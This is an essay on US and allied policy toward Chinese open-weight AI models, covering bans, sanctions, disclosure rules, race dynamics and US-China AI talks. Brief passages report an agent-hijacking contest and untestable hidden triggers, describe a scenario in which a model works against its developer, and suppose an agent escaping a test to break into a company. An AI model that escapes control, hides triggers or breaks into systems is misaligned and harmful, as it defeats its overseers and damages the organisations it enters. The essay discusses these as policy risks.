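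Texas banned DeepSeek from state-owned devices on 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1 came out, and New York and Virginia followed within two weeks. Such bans are easy to impose because any employer can decide what its staff install. They stop employees from sending official text to China, but they don't prevent a contractor from selling the same government a product built on a Chinese model.

On 20 October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order telling federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they have, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The order is dated 24 July and was issued under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Under that act, a council of officials from several agencies examines a supplier and recommends action, the supplier can object,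 and the homeland security secretary decides for civilian agencies. Agencies can ask for exceptions, and the order does not cover national security systems. In its defence policy act for 2026, Congress had already told the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI. Private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

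The order also covers outside products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", but it isn't clear which products that includes. A programming tool built on R1 surely counts. Kimi K2 might too, since Moonshot based its design on DeepSeek-V3, and so might an American model trained with DeepSeek's GRPO method. But the order names only DeepSeek. Reuters reported in September that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, and the order wouldn't obviously prevent that.

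John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wants to close this gap with his No Adversarial AI Act, which would ban federal systems from using any model from a "foreign adversary" country. The bill had not passed when he welcomed the DHS order in the committee's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). In its 2025 report on DeepSeek, the committee had already called for a ban on federal use of Chinese models, according to CyberScoop.

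### Blacklists and sanctions

The Entity List only restricts what people may supply to a company. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, but anyone in the United States can still download Zhipu's GLM-5.3. The restrictions also did not stop Zhipu from going public in Hong Kong or releasing the best open-weight model for hacking, though it might have done better still with free access to American technology.

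Adding Moonshot or DeepSeek would have less effect now than a year ago, because the remote-access rule of November 2026 already limits the chips any Chinese company can rent abroad.

Sanctions could do more, because they can stop Americans from paying a foreign company. In April 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga drafted a bill that would require the government to identify Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly copy American models, and then to consider penalties. Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) reports that these could include the Entity List and the president's emergency economic powers under a 1977 law, which allow him to ban such payments. If he used those powers against Moonshot, American hosts could no longer share their Kimi K3 revenue with it.

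However, the 1977 law exempts "informational materials", and federal judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Published weights might also be exempt, but no court has ruled on this. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that the administration could sanction companies found guilty of stealing intellectual property through distillation, but it had not done so by late November.

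### Liability for hosts

American courts can easily enforce rulings against companies such as Fireworks AI and Together AI, which run Chinese models for American customers, but not against Moonshot. Congress could make these hosting companies pay for harm caused by a model they run unless they had tested it and screened their customers' requests. It has not passed such a law, though victims might already be able to sue under existing negligence law.

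In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a much harsher bill that would have banned all imports of Chinese AI technology, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison.

Liability would probably make hosts more careful, but it could also drive them to drop Chinese models. Some of their customers would then run the weights themselves, with less expertise, or send their data to the developer's API in China. Liability for hosts would not affect criminals who run their own copies.

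### Compulsory disclosure

On 18 November 2026 Reuters reported that the US Treasury and the White House science office had discussed requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three unnamed sources told Reuters the aim was to discourage their use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. The report, carried by AsiaOne as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), said it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

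Officials may have preferred a mild measure for political reasons. Trump was notably warm towards President Xi when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, while the scandal around Nvidia's Jensen Huang had increased pressure in Washington to be tougher on China. Moolenaar welcomed the disclosure plan, but no formal proposal had followed by early December.

A notice saying only that a company "uses Chinese AI" could mislead customers, who might assume that their personal data goes to China, which is not the case at Airbnb or Thomson Reuters. Airbnb told Reuters that its AI runs "overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that approved providers in the United States run the few Chinese ones it uses. Thomson Reuters, which owns the news agency, said it had "substantially retrained" Qwen and kept it on its own systems. A notice would be more useful if it stated which model a product is based on, who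 runs it and where the data goes.

Companies might also challenge a disclosure rule in court. In 2015 a federal appeals court struck down part of a rule that required companies to disclose on their websites when their products had not been found free of "conflict minerals" from central Africa. The judges thought this forced companies to condemn their own products. A plain statement that a product contains Qwen is more neutral, but companies could argue that the government intends to shame them.

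### The House committees' report

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House China committee published a report on 20 November that combines several of these measures. They had announced their investigation on 29 April in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), which named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax. The committees wrote first to Airbnb and Anysphere, and had also written to DoorDash by the end of July.

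Over seven months, the committees collected documents, written answers and internal test records from the three companies. They also held closed meetings with federal agencies, industry and academics, consulted AI developers and security executives, and received classified briefings. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), they were partly trying to judge whether American companies have to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones.

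The House Homeland Security Committee report has five findings:

- American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of this use is hard to track.
- They choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best, and the United States has no open-weight model that competes on both price and performance.
- Much of the Chinese developers' apparent progress comes from abilities extracted from American models, and American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese ones.
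- Beijing deliberately uses open release to make other countries dependent, and the developers have started to charge for their models.
- The risks grow as the models improve, and ordinary tests may miss differences in how they behave.

The committees had good access to evidence about why companies adopt these models, but examples from three well-known companies don't show how common the practice is. The finding about American alternatives is convincing, since even Amazon's Ergo trails the best Chinese models. The claims about distillation and Beijing's strategy are overstated, because distillation explains little of the progress in architecture and training efficiency, and Chinese companies were publishing their models before the state made this a policy.

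The report makes 12 recommendations under five headings: build an American alternative, know what is running, share information about threats and strengthen defences, impose costs on illicit extraction, and set durable rules with allies. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the main ones, including an American open-weight initiative, a standard for recording where models come from, an AI bill of materials and systematic testing of Chinese models. The committees would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

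The infrastructure ban would most affect private companies, which own most of America's power grids, pipelines and hospitals. Its effect would depend heavily on the definition of "sensitive". It makes sense to stop a utility from using a model of doubtful reliability to control a power grid, but much less sense to stop it from using the model to sort customers' emails.

Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours a hard line on China, told Smalley that companies and utilities will always ignore security to save money upfront. Airbnb's decision to use only American hosting providers suggests that at least some companies consider security.

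### Whether the models are like Huawei's equipment

The chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and Moolenaar, argue that America has made this mistake before. The House intelligence committee warned about Huawei and ZTE in 2012, but carriers, mostly small and rural, kept buying their equipment until Congress had to pay for its replacement. DJI's cheap drones then spread among police forces, farmers and power companies before the government restricted new foreign-made models in December 2025.

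Replacing a Chinese AI model is different from replacing Huawei equipment. A carrier replacing a Huawei radio has to buy another one and send a crew up a mast, while a company replacing Qwen needs no new hardware, even if the work takes months. Manufacturers may also be able to access network equipment and drones through updates, but not model weights on an offline server.

Chinese models are harder to keep out of the United States than equipment, though. The Federal Communications Commission has to approve radio equipment before anyone can sell it in the country, so it could stop new DJI drones by refusing approval. No agency has to approve AI models, and a copy can cross the border in minutes. Renamed derivatives are also hard to trace, as the chairmen warn.

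Chinese telecoms equipment has proved difficult to remove from American networks. In August 2026, House investigators found that Chinese telecoms firms had kept footholds there despite federal crackdowns (DiMolfetta, 2026, *House probe finds gaps in U.S. effort to remove Chinese telecom risks*). A similar search for Chinese AI models would miss many more, because models are harder to see and count than equipment.

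Cheap Chinese models may well spread as Huawei's equipment did, but replacing them should cost far less than the chairmen fear. Finding them will be the hard part, so the bill of materials is one of the committees' better ideas. A company that records which models it uses now, and builds its software so that it can swap them, will have little work to do if it has to remove them later.

### Support for American open-weight models

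Garbarino and Moolenaar asked Trump to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing power and to tell agencies to use those developers' products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. Congress was already considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, as The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported in September.

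Computing power for one training run is cheap by the standards of government. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations to train. At the speed and rental price of the V3 run, the same amount of training would take

9.7 × 10^24 / (330 × 10^12 × 3,600) ≈ 8.2 million chip-hours

8.2 million × $2 ≈ $16 million.

The $5 billion for replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment would pay for about 300 such training runs. But that estimate leaves out experiments, data and staff, which make up most of the cost of developing a model. American developers would also have to keep releasing good new models to stop customers from returning to Qwen.

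Several American companies already publish model weights, including Amazon (Ergo), Meta (Muse Glimmer), Nvidia (Nemotron), Reflection AI (Beam) and Thinking Machines (Inkling). Federal purchases could help them find customers. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* instead proposes a legal "safe harbor" for open weights. This could reassure developers that fear being sued over how others use their models, but if the conditions were too easy to meet, it would also weaken the incentive to test models before release.

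Subsidies need no inspectors and let companies keep using Chinese models. They could reduce dependence on China, but they would do nothing about criminals, who can use an American model that is good at hacking just as easily as GLM-5.3.

### How other governments responded

Other governments acted against DeepSeek earlier than the DHS did, and mostly because of what happens to users' data.

| Government | Date | Action | Main reason |
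|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30 January 2025 | Data authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data | Unsatisfactory answers about compliance with EU privacy law |
| Australia | 4 February 2025 | Federal bodies had to block and remove DeepSeek's products | China could obtain official data |
| South Korea | February 2025 | Restrictions on government computers | Data collection and possible leaks |
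| Berlin, Germany | 27 June 2025 | Data commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content | Transfers to China without adequate protection |
| Czech Republic | 9 July 2025 | Cybersecurity agency issued a formal warning, and the cabinet banned DeepSeek's products in public administration | Chinese authorities could demand the data |

Australia's direction came under its protective security rules, which bind government departments but not citizens. The Czech warning went further because operators of critical systems had to account for the threat in their risk assessments. It exempted open DeepSeek models run locally without any contact with the company's servers. If the concern is data, that exemption makes much more sense than a ban on everything DeepSeek has made.

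DeepSeek had told the Italian authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority disagreed because Italians were using the service. Berlin's data commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to stop the transfers or withdraw its app. When it did neither, she reported the app to Apple and Google under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to consider reports of illegal content. The two companies then had to decide whether to remove the app from their stores. Removal would make it harder to find, but people could still use DeepSeek's website.

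Italy's competition authority also investigated whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its answers might be false, an issue the US government has shown little interest in. The authority closed the case after DeepSeek promised better warnings.

The European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose models from any country. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must then test for serious risks, reduce them and report incidents. V4-Pro, at about 9.7 × 10^24, is just below the line by the rule of thumb, and post-training could easily have pushed it over. Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would cross it after

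10^25 / (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 16 trillion tokens.

Moonshot had already used 15.5 trillion for the much smaller K2, so K3 is very likely above it.

Open-weight models below the threshold are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, but only if the licence is truly free. K3's licence probably doesn't qualify, because large hosts have to negotiate a commercial agreement. The Act gave the European Commission power to fine developers from August 2026, but the Commission may find it hard to collect a fine from a company with no European office, and it can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

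Britain has concentrated on measuring the risks. When other governments were banning DeepSeek in early 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, let users decide whether to use the app while officials studied it. In July 2026 UK AISI and its American counterpart tested K3's hacking ability.

Italy's data authority has little China-related reason to object when an Italian company runs Qwen in Milan. Many officials in Washington would still object to an American company running it in the United States, because they also want to protect American developers from competition and punish distillation. European governments have a smaller AI industry to protect, and European companies can use Chinese weights to depend less on American suppliers.

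### Objections and a middle course

CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) observes that an industry letter of 27 July 2026 on open-weight models did not mention China. Moonshot had promised K3's weights for the same day. The omission is convenient, since open models in general are easier to defend than Moonshot's. But there is a good reason to discuss Chinese and other open models together, because a badly written law against Chinese weights could also apply to American models derived from them.

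Nvidia's Jensen Huang was more direct that summer, telling Axios that "open-source models that are excellent should be used". Nvidia sells the chips that run them, so it gains whichever model a customer picks. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers on 2 December to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that businesses across the economy benefit from lower AI costs (Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

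The cost of a ban to a small company would depend on how it uses the models. A company that pays for access through an API could switch to a cheap American model such as Grok 4.5. One that has trained Qwen on its own data would have to repeat that training on a weaker American model, probably with far fewer engineers than DoorDash has.

A ban on private use would also raise a free-speech problem. American appeals courts have treated computer source code as protected speech, and in 1965 the Supreme Court ruled that Americans have a right to receive foreign political propaganda by post. It is unclear whether judges would protect model weights too, since weights are numbers that run a chatbot and are more like a machine than a pamphlet. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, mainly because the app collected data on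 170 million Americans. That reason would not apply to weights on an offline server. A ban would also be hard to enforce, because the government can't inspect every private computer. Restricting only the government's own purchases avoids both problems.

China's embassy in Washington responded to the disclosure plan by saying that politicising technology would "only stifle global AI advances". Beijing tightly controls which chatbots the Chinese public may use, which weakens any complaint it makes about access.

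CNAS opposes both a ban and inaction. It wants the government to test the models so that officials and companies can manage the risks. It takes a harder line on the developers than on American users, calling for the United States to "go on offense" and "degrade" the developers.

Testing is the more promising half of this plan. CAISI had published five reports on Chinese models by August 2026 and assessed K3 within a week of its release, fast enough to help a company that is still choosing a model. Officials could use such results to decide which jobs a model is fit for, rather than asking only where it comes from. But they would then have to hold American models to the same standard, and some would do badly. In the public contest on hijacking agents, attackers succeeded more often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro than against Kimi K2. Tests also can't rule out a hidden trigger, so a government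 may still reasonably refuse to use a model in its most sensitive systems because it doesn't trust the developer.

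## How a close rival changes the argument about speed and caution

China is often central to arguments about how fast to develop AI. If American companies slow down to make their models safer, a Chinese company a few months behind could overtake them. Whether that is a good reason to hurry depends on what each side wants, how large the lead is and how the follower would react if the leader slowed down.

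### What the race is for

Many people at American AI companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told the House China committee that Chinese policymakers instead want AI to raise productivity in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices. In his account, China is racing to make models efficient, get people to use them and put AI into machines. The Chinese company Unitree, for example, said it had made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and local governments have helped set up laboratories where human operators produce training data for robots.

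The founders of the leading Chinese AI companies talk more like their American competitors. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng was still telling investors in 2026 that he was pursuing AGI, and Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, has said he has the same goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further in September 2025, calling AGI only a starting point on the way to superintelligence.

Both accounts can be true, because Chan is mainly describing the government and the founders are describing their own companies. Beijing's AI+ plan sets targets for how widely people use AI, and a company can help meet them with its current model while it trains a stronger one. Often the same model serves both purposes. For example, an agent that can write and test software by itself is useful to a car maker and is also a step towards AGI. Beijing has not had to choose between wide use and AGI, because founders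 and private investors have paid for most of the work.

If Chan is right, Beijing is less likely to launch a crash programme that gives AGI developers all the chips and money they want. But he attributes China's priorities partly to its shortage of chips and capital, so they could change if the shortage eased or if Chinese leaders became convinced that AGI was near. A company could also build a dangerous model even if its government didn't share its ambitions.

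### A model of two teams racing

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, use a simple mathematical model to study how competition affects safety. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a level of ability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

c − s,

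and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The teams don't care who wins when e is 0, but when e is 1, each thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

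Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's ability, and the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ. The follower can win by setting its safety just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking therefore pays if

s − Δ > s(1 − e), which is the same as s > Δ/e.

Let Δ be the leader's lead in capability and e be how much each team minds the other winning. The leader can't be more cautious than Δ/e without tempting the follower to cut corners and win. If Δ/e is 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe.

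Take an enmity of 0.5, so that each team thinks a rival's success is half as good as its own. With a wide gap of 0.4:

leader's safety = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, so the chance of disaster is 20%.

With a narrow gap of 0.1:

leader's safety = 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%.

If the leader in the narrow race tried to keep its safety at 0.8, the follower could win with a safety of just under 0.7. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.7 to the follower, compared with 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for letting the leader win. The leader would then have to lower its own safety, the follower would lower its safety again, and so on until the leader's safety reached 0.2.

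Reducing enmity between the rivals helps as much as widening the gap between them. If enmity in the narrow race fell from 0.5 to 0.2, the leader's safety would rise to 0.5 and the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 50%.

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, and so does giving them more information about one another's ability. Suppose enmity is 1 and each team's ability is a random number between 0 and 1. If two teams know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own, the chance of disaster is 50%. If they know everyone's, it averages 67%. With five teams, the figures are 80% and 83%. Teams that know they are nearly level know that a small cut in safety could decide the race. Benchmarks and published weights give AI companies some of this information, though competitors can't see one another's unreleased models.

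### How the real race differs from the model

These percentages come from invented numbers, so only their direction matters. Armstrong and colleagues assume that one team wins everything in a single step, whereas real companies release a new model every few months and can learn from their accidents. They also assume that precautions always cost speed. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that developers may need some safety for their AI to work well in the real world. That is true of reliability, which customers pay for, but less true of precautions against a rare catastrophe, which bring in no sales.

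In the model, each team's ability is also fixed and independent of the others'. Real followers learn from the leader's published methods and by training on its AI models' answers, which is called distillation.

The most important difference is that the closest rival to Anthropic or OpenAI is usually another American company, and in the model the leader's caution depends on its closest rival. In early December 2026, the leading closed models were within about a point of one another on the Artificial Analysis index, and all were well ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro. American companies would therefore have reason to hurry even if every Chinese developer closed down.

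A more distant rival can limit the leader's safety more than a closer one if it is more hostile. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but one can repeat the calculation for each rival separately. An American follower with a gap of 0.05 and an enmity of 0.1 would let the leader keep its safety at 0.5, while a Chinese follower with a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8 would limit it to 0.25.

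The enmity that matters in this calculation is the follower's, meaning how badly a Chinese company or the Chinese government would take an American victory. Beijing can tolerate coming second if it mainly wants useful AI and expects to be able to copy or buy it, but not if it expects Washington to use superintelligence against it. The dispute over China's aims therefore bears on how cautious an American front-runner can be without losing its lead.

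### Whether a close rival rules out slowing down

Vice President JD Vance made the simplest form of the argument in a May 2025 interview, when he asked whether China would pause if the United States did. He suggested that if it didn't, Americans might end up at the mercy of Chinese AI. Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in AI (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a defensive version of the case in November 2026, saying that American companies had to keep their lead as the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

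Kimi K3 made this argument more persuasive. After the model's release in July, Chan (2026) wrote in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* that many people had expected China to need months, or even more than a year, to match Anthropic's Mythos, but that this might now be "around the corner". He was right about at least one skill. In Anthropic's September tests, GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview at developing attacks.

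A close rival limits how long one side can pause alone, but it doesn't rule out caution. If the American lead is about six months, a three-month pause would halve it and a six-month pause would erase it. Many precautions take far less time. A company can spend three weeks testing a model for hacking ability and still release it months ahead of its Chinese rivals.

The argument for speed also assumes that coming second is worse than the risks of hurrying. That may be true if the main danger is Chinese domination and the technology is fairly safe. If the main danger is that people lose control of the AI, it matters much less which country's company makes the mistake. Chinese developers can make the same argument about American ones, and if both sides act on it, both take more risk without either gaining a lead.

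Many supporters of a pause want the United States and China to stop together. A narrow gap might make that easier to negotiate, because a country only a few months behind gives up less by agreeing to stay where it is than one years behind.

### Buying a lead with chip controls

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that the United States can develop AI more cautiously if it slows China down. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called it unrealistic to stop AI development or slow it substantially. But he thought that denying China chips and chipmaking equipment could set it back a few years, and that democracies could use this time to build powerful AI more carefully.

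In the race model, the controls are an attempt to raise Δ. This works only if they delay Chinese companies. The evidence so far shows that access to chips limits those companies, but not by how much. Bessent, who is optimistic about this, said in November that Chinese chip makers were "probably many years behind".

Amodei's argument also depends on American companies using the extra time for safety. The export controls don't require this, and a company that slowed down alone would lose customers to an American competitor. Using the lead for safety would take a law or an agreement that bound all the leading American companies. Amodei's company would also gain from weaker Chinese competition, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

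Controls can also increase enmity. If they doubled the gap from 0.1 to 0.2 but also doubled enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety would stay at 0.2. Trump seems to recognise this kind of trade-off. Tang reports that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on the chip-rental company Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. But the evidence from November is reassuring. The Commerce Department issued its rule on renting chips abroad on the day Trump left for Asia, and he and Xi still discussed AI safety three days later.

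The reaction could be stronger if Beijing thought it was about to fall behind for good. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a country close to controlling superintelligence alone should expect its rivals to sabotage the project with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. They thought this threat might deter countries from trying. It also means a large lead isn't necessarily safe.

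### Whether followers would slow down with the leader

Others think the fear of being overtaken is exaggerated because Chinese companies mainly follow American ones. Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued this in *Foreign Affairs* in June 2023. They pointed out that Chinese developers relied heavily on research from abroad, so they would have less to copy if American companies slowed down. They concluded that American regulation would not give China the lead.

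This argument was stronger in 2023, when the three judged Chinese models to be years behind. DeepSeek and Moonshot have since developed important methods of their own. Chan thinks it is much harder to believe that Chinese companies keep up through distillation alone now that K3 is close to the best American models.

Still, catching up is easier than leading. A follower knows that a problem can be solved and roughly what the solution looks like. If American companies stopped training new models but kept selling their current ones, Chinese developers could keep learning from those models until they caught up. After that, they would have to make progress without a leader to follow.

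If American companies lead by six months and pause for twelve, Chinese companies moving at their usual speed catch up after six. If the Chinese companies then advance at half speed because they have nobody to follow, they are three months ahead when the pause ends. If they can't advance at all, the two sides are level. Half speed is a guess, because no Chinese company has been clearly ahead in general ability for long enough to show how fast it could move without a leader. The shortage of chips would slow the Chinese companies in either case.

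Toner, Xiao and Ding's argument therefore gives good reason to expect that a short pause would reduce the American lead over China by less than the simplest forecast suggests, but it does not justify assuming that a long pause would leave the lead intact.

### When AI speeds up AI research

A lead of a few months could become much more important if AI takes over the work of AI researchers. Suppose the leader builds a model that makes its research three times as fast, and its follower reaches the same point six months later. In those six months the leader makes

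6 × 3 = 18 months

of progress at the old speed. Once the follower also has such a model, both advance three times as fast. The lag is still six months, but the difference in ability is now three times as large. If each new model speeds up research further, the difference keeps growing.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes how a close rival could affect a decision to slow down. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its research, and China steals the weights of one of its models. OpenBrain then finds signs that its newest model is working against it, while its Chinese rival is about two months behind. In one ending, the company and the government decide that slowing down would put their lead at too much risk, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, they slow down and switch to a model they can understand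 better. The government helps by moving other American companies' computing power to OpenBrain, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's total from 20% to 50%.

Both endings begin with the same two-month lead, so even in this scenario a close rival does not make rushing unavoidable. But it does give people who want to keep going a powerful argument at the worst moment.

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project published much shorter timelines. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* gives a unanimous forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The forecast relies mainly on an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at one company, which is a poor guide to the speed-up at DeepSeek or Moonshot. If the forecast is right, though, governments have about a year to decide how an American lead should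 be used.

The gap may widen less than calculated. Researchers test ideas by training models, so if a company's programmers work three times as fast but it has the same number of chips, its progress may be much less than three times as fast. This limit would slow both sides but hurt the Chinese companies more, because they have fewer chips. If the leader sells the model that provides the speed-up, followers can also gain some of the speed-up by using the model, as Alibaba's staff did with Claude.

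A leading developer that wanted to keep its advantage could use its best model only internally. Competitors could then neither rent nor distil it, but regulators and outside researchers would also know less about it. Public estimates of how far competitors lag behind would become less useful too.

In January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, Amodei wrote that a temporary lead might become a lasting one because AI can help build better AI. That would give the leader a reason to rush through the stage at which mistakes are most dangerous, and give the follower its strongest reason to do the same.

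### How talk of a race can start one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talking about AI as a race could do harm whether or not one was under way. Such talk makes careful discussion seem optional, and it can persuade another country to start racing. If American officials keep saying they must reach superintelligence before China, Chinese officials who wanted better factory software may decide they need superintelligence too. American officials can then cite the new Chinese programme as proof that they were right.

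The evidence for this effect is stronger for American actions than for American words. Chan describes how restrictions on Huawei and chip exports led Beijing to make self-sufficiency in chips a national priority.

Talk of a race explains much less about what the companies do than about what governments do. Liang founded DeepSeek in 2023 to pursue AGI, well before most American politicians had heard of him, and OpenAI and Anthropic would compete fiercely even if China had no AI industry. Calmer language might help prevent a government crash programme, but it would not stop the companies from racing each other.

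### Chinese models in the debate over a ban

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Congress has not passed. According to the magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development.

Such a law would bind OpenAI but not a company that trains its models in Beijing, and opponents can cite K3 to make that objection. Washington could use chip controls to slow Chinese developers during an American pause, as Amodei proposes for a milder slowdown. But the controls would become less effective as Chinese chips improved, and a permanent ban would eventually need China's agreement. A ban on models already available for download would also be very hard to enforce against people who run them at home.

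Casar has called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. It would target the stage at which a gap of months could widen fastest. But companies do this research in private, and an AI that helps programmers is hard to distinguish from one that improves itself. The United States would struggle to check whether Alibaba was complying, and so would China with Google.

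The idea has some support among Chinese scientists, though they don't make government policy. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, called for several red lines, including a ban on AI systems copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November. At the first meeting, in Beijing, they agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and Trump invited Xi to Washington.

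AI was more prominent at the Washington meeting in September. The two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which use different names for the subject. The White House statement refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, while the Chinese one refers to "AI". An American official who mentions a superintelligence dialogue may therefore mean talks about ordinary chatbots as well.

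Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that Trump and Xi had reached no formal AI agreement. Analysts nevertheless said in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) that the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces.

The incident channel has a much less clear purpose than the Cold War telephone hotline to which some people compared it. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report. By mid-November, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

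Bessent described a more ambitious dialogue on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping people in command of them. But he warned against "illusions" about their differences. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

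The third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, was very friendly. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug, but the leaders did not settle their disputes over AI chips and export controls. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He first said this covered "any military decisions" and then "major military actions", which would leave armed forces much more freedom. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had already agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Even the narrower version would go well beyond that, but neither country has explained how the other could check its compliance.

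Trump also told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least "minimum guardrails" for AI, though they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back, while Xi called for cooperation on safety and for human control of the technology (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). This difference doesn't prove that China is more willing to accept limits, because the country that is behind usually has less to lose from rules that slow the leader.

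None of these commitments limits how powerful a model either country may train or publish, but they could reduce hostility and the risk that one side mistakes an accident for an attack. For example, if an autonomous agent escaped from an American test and broke into a Chinese company, China could mistake it for an American intelligence operation. A quick warning might prevent retaliation. American models have already broken into real companies during tests. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

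### What published weights do to an agreement

A developer can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous and tell the other government that it has done so, but nobody can recall the copies of a model whose weights are public. In that case, an alert through the incident channel can only help people prepare.

An agreement on open-weight models would therefore have to take effect before release, which makes pre-release testing the most important of the subjects Bessent listed. The two governments could agree on tests of whether a model can help with hacking or biological weapons, and on scores above which no developer may publish weights. Beijing may soon have a way to enforce such a limit, since its proposed export controls would let officials review new weights before they leave the country. Washington has no comparable power over American developers.

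Open weights also make part of an agreement easier to check. American officials can download a Chinese model and test it without asking permission, as they did with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Chinese officials can do the same with Amazon's Ergo. If a developer published a model above the limit, the other side would soon know, though by then it would be too late to stop people copying it. Models that developers train but don't release are much harder to check.

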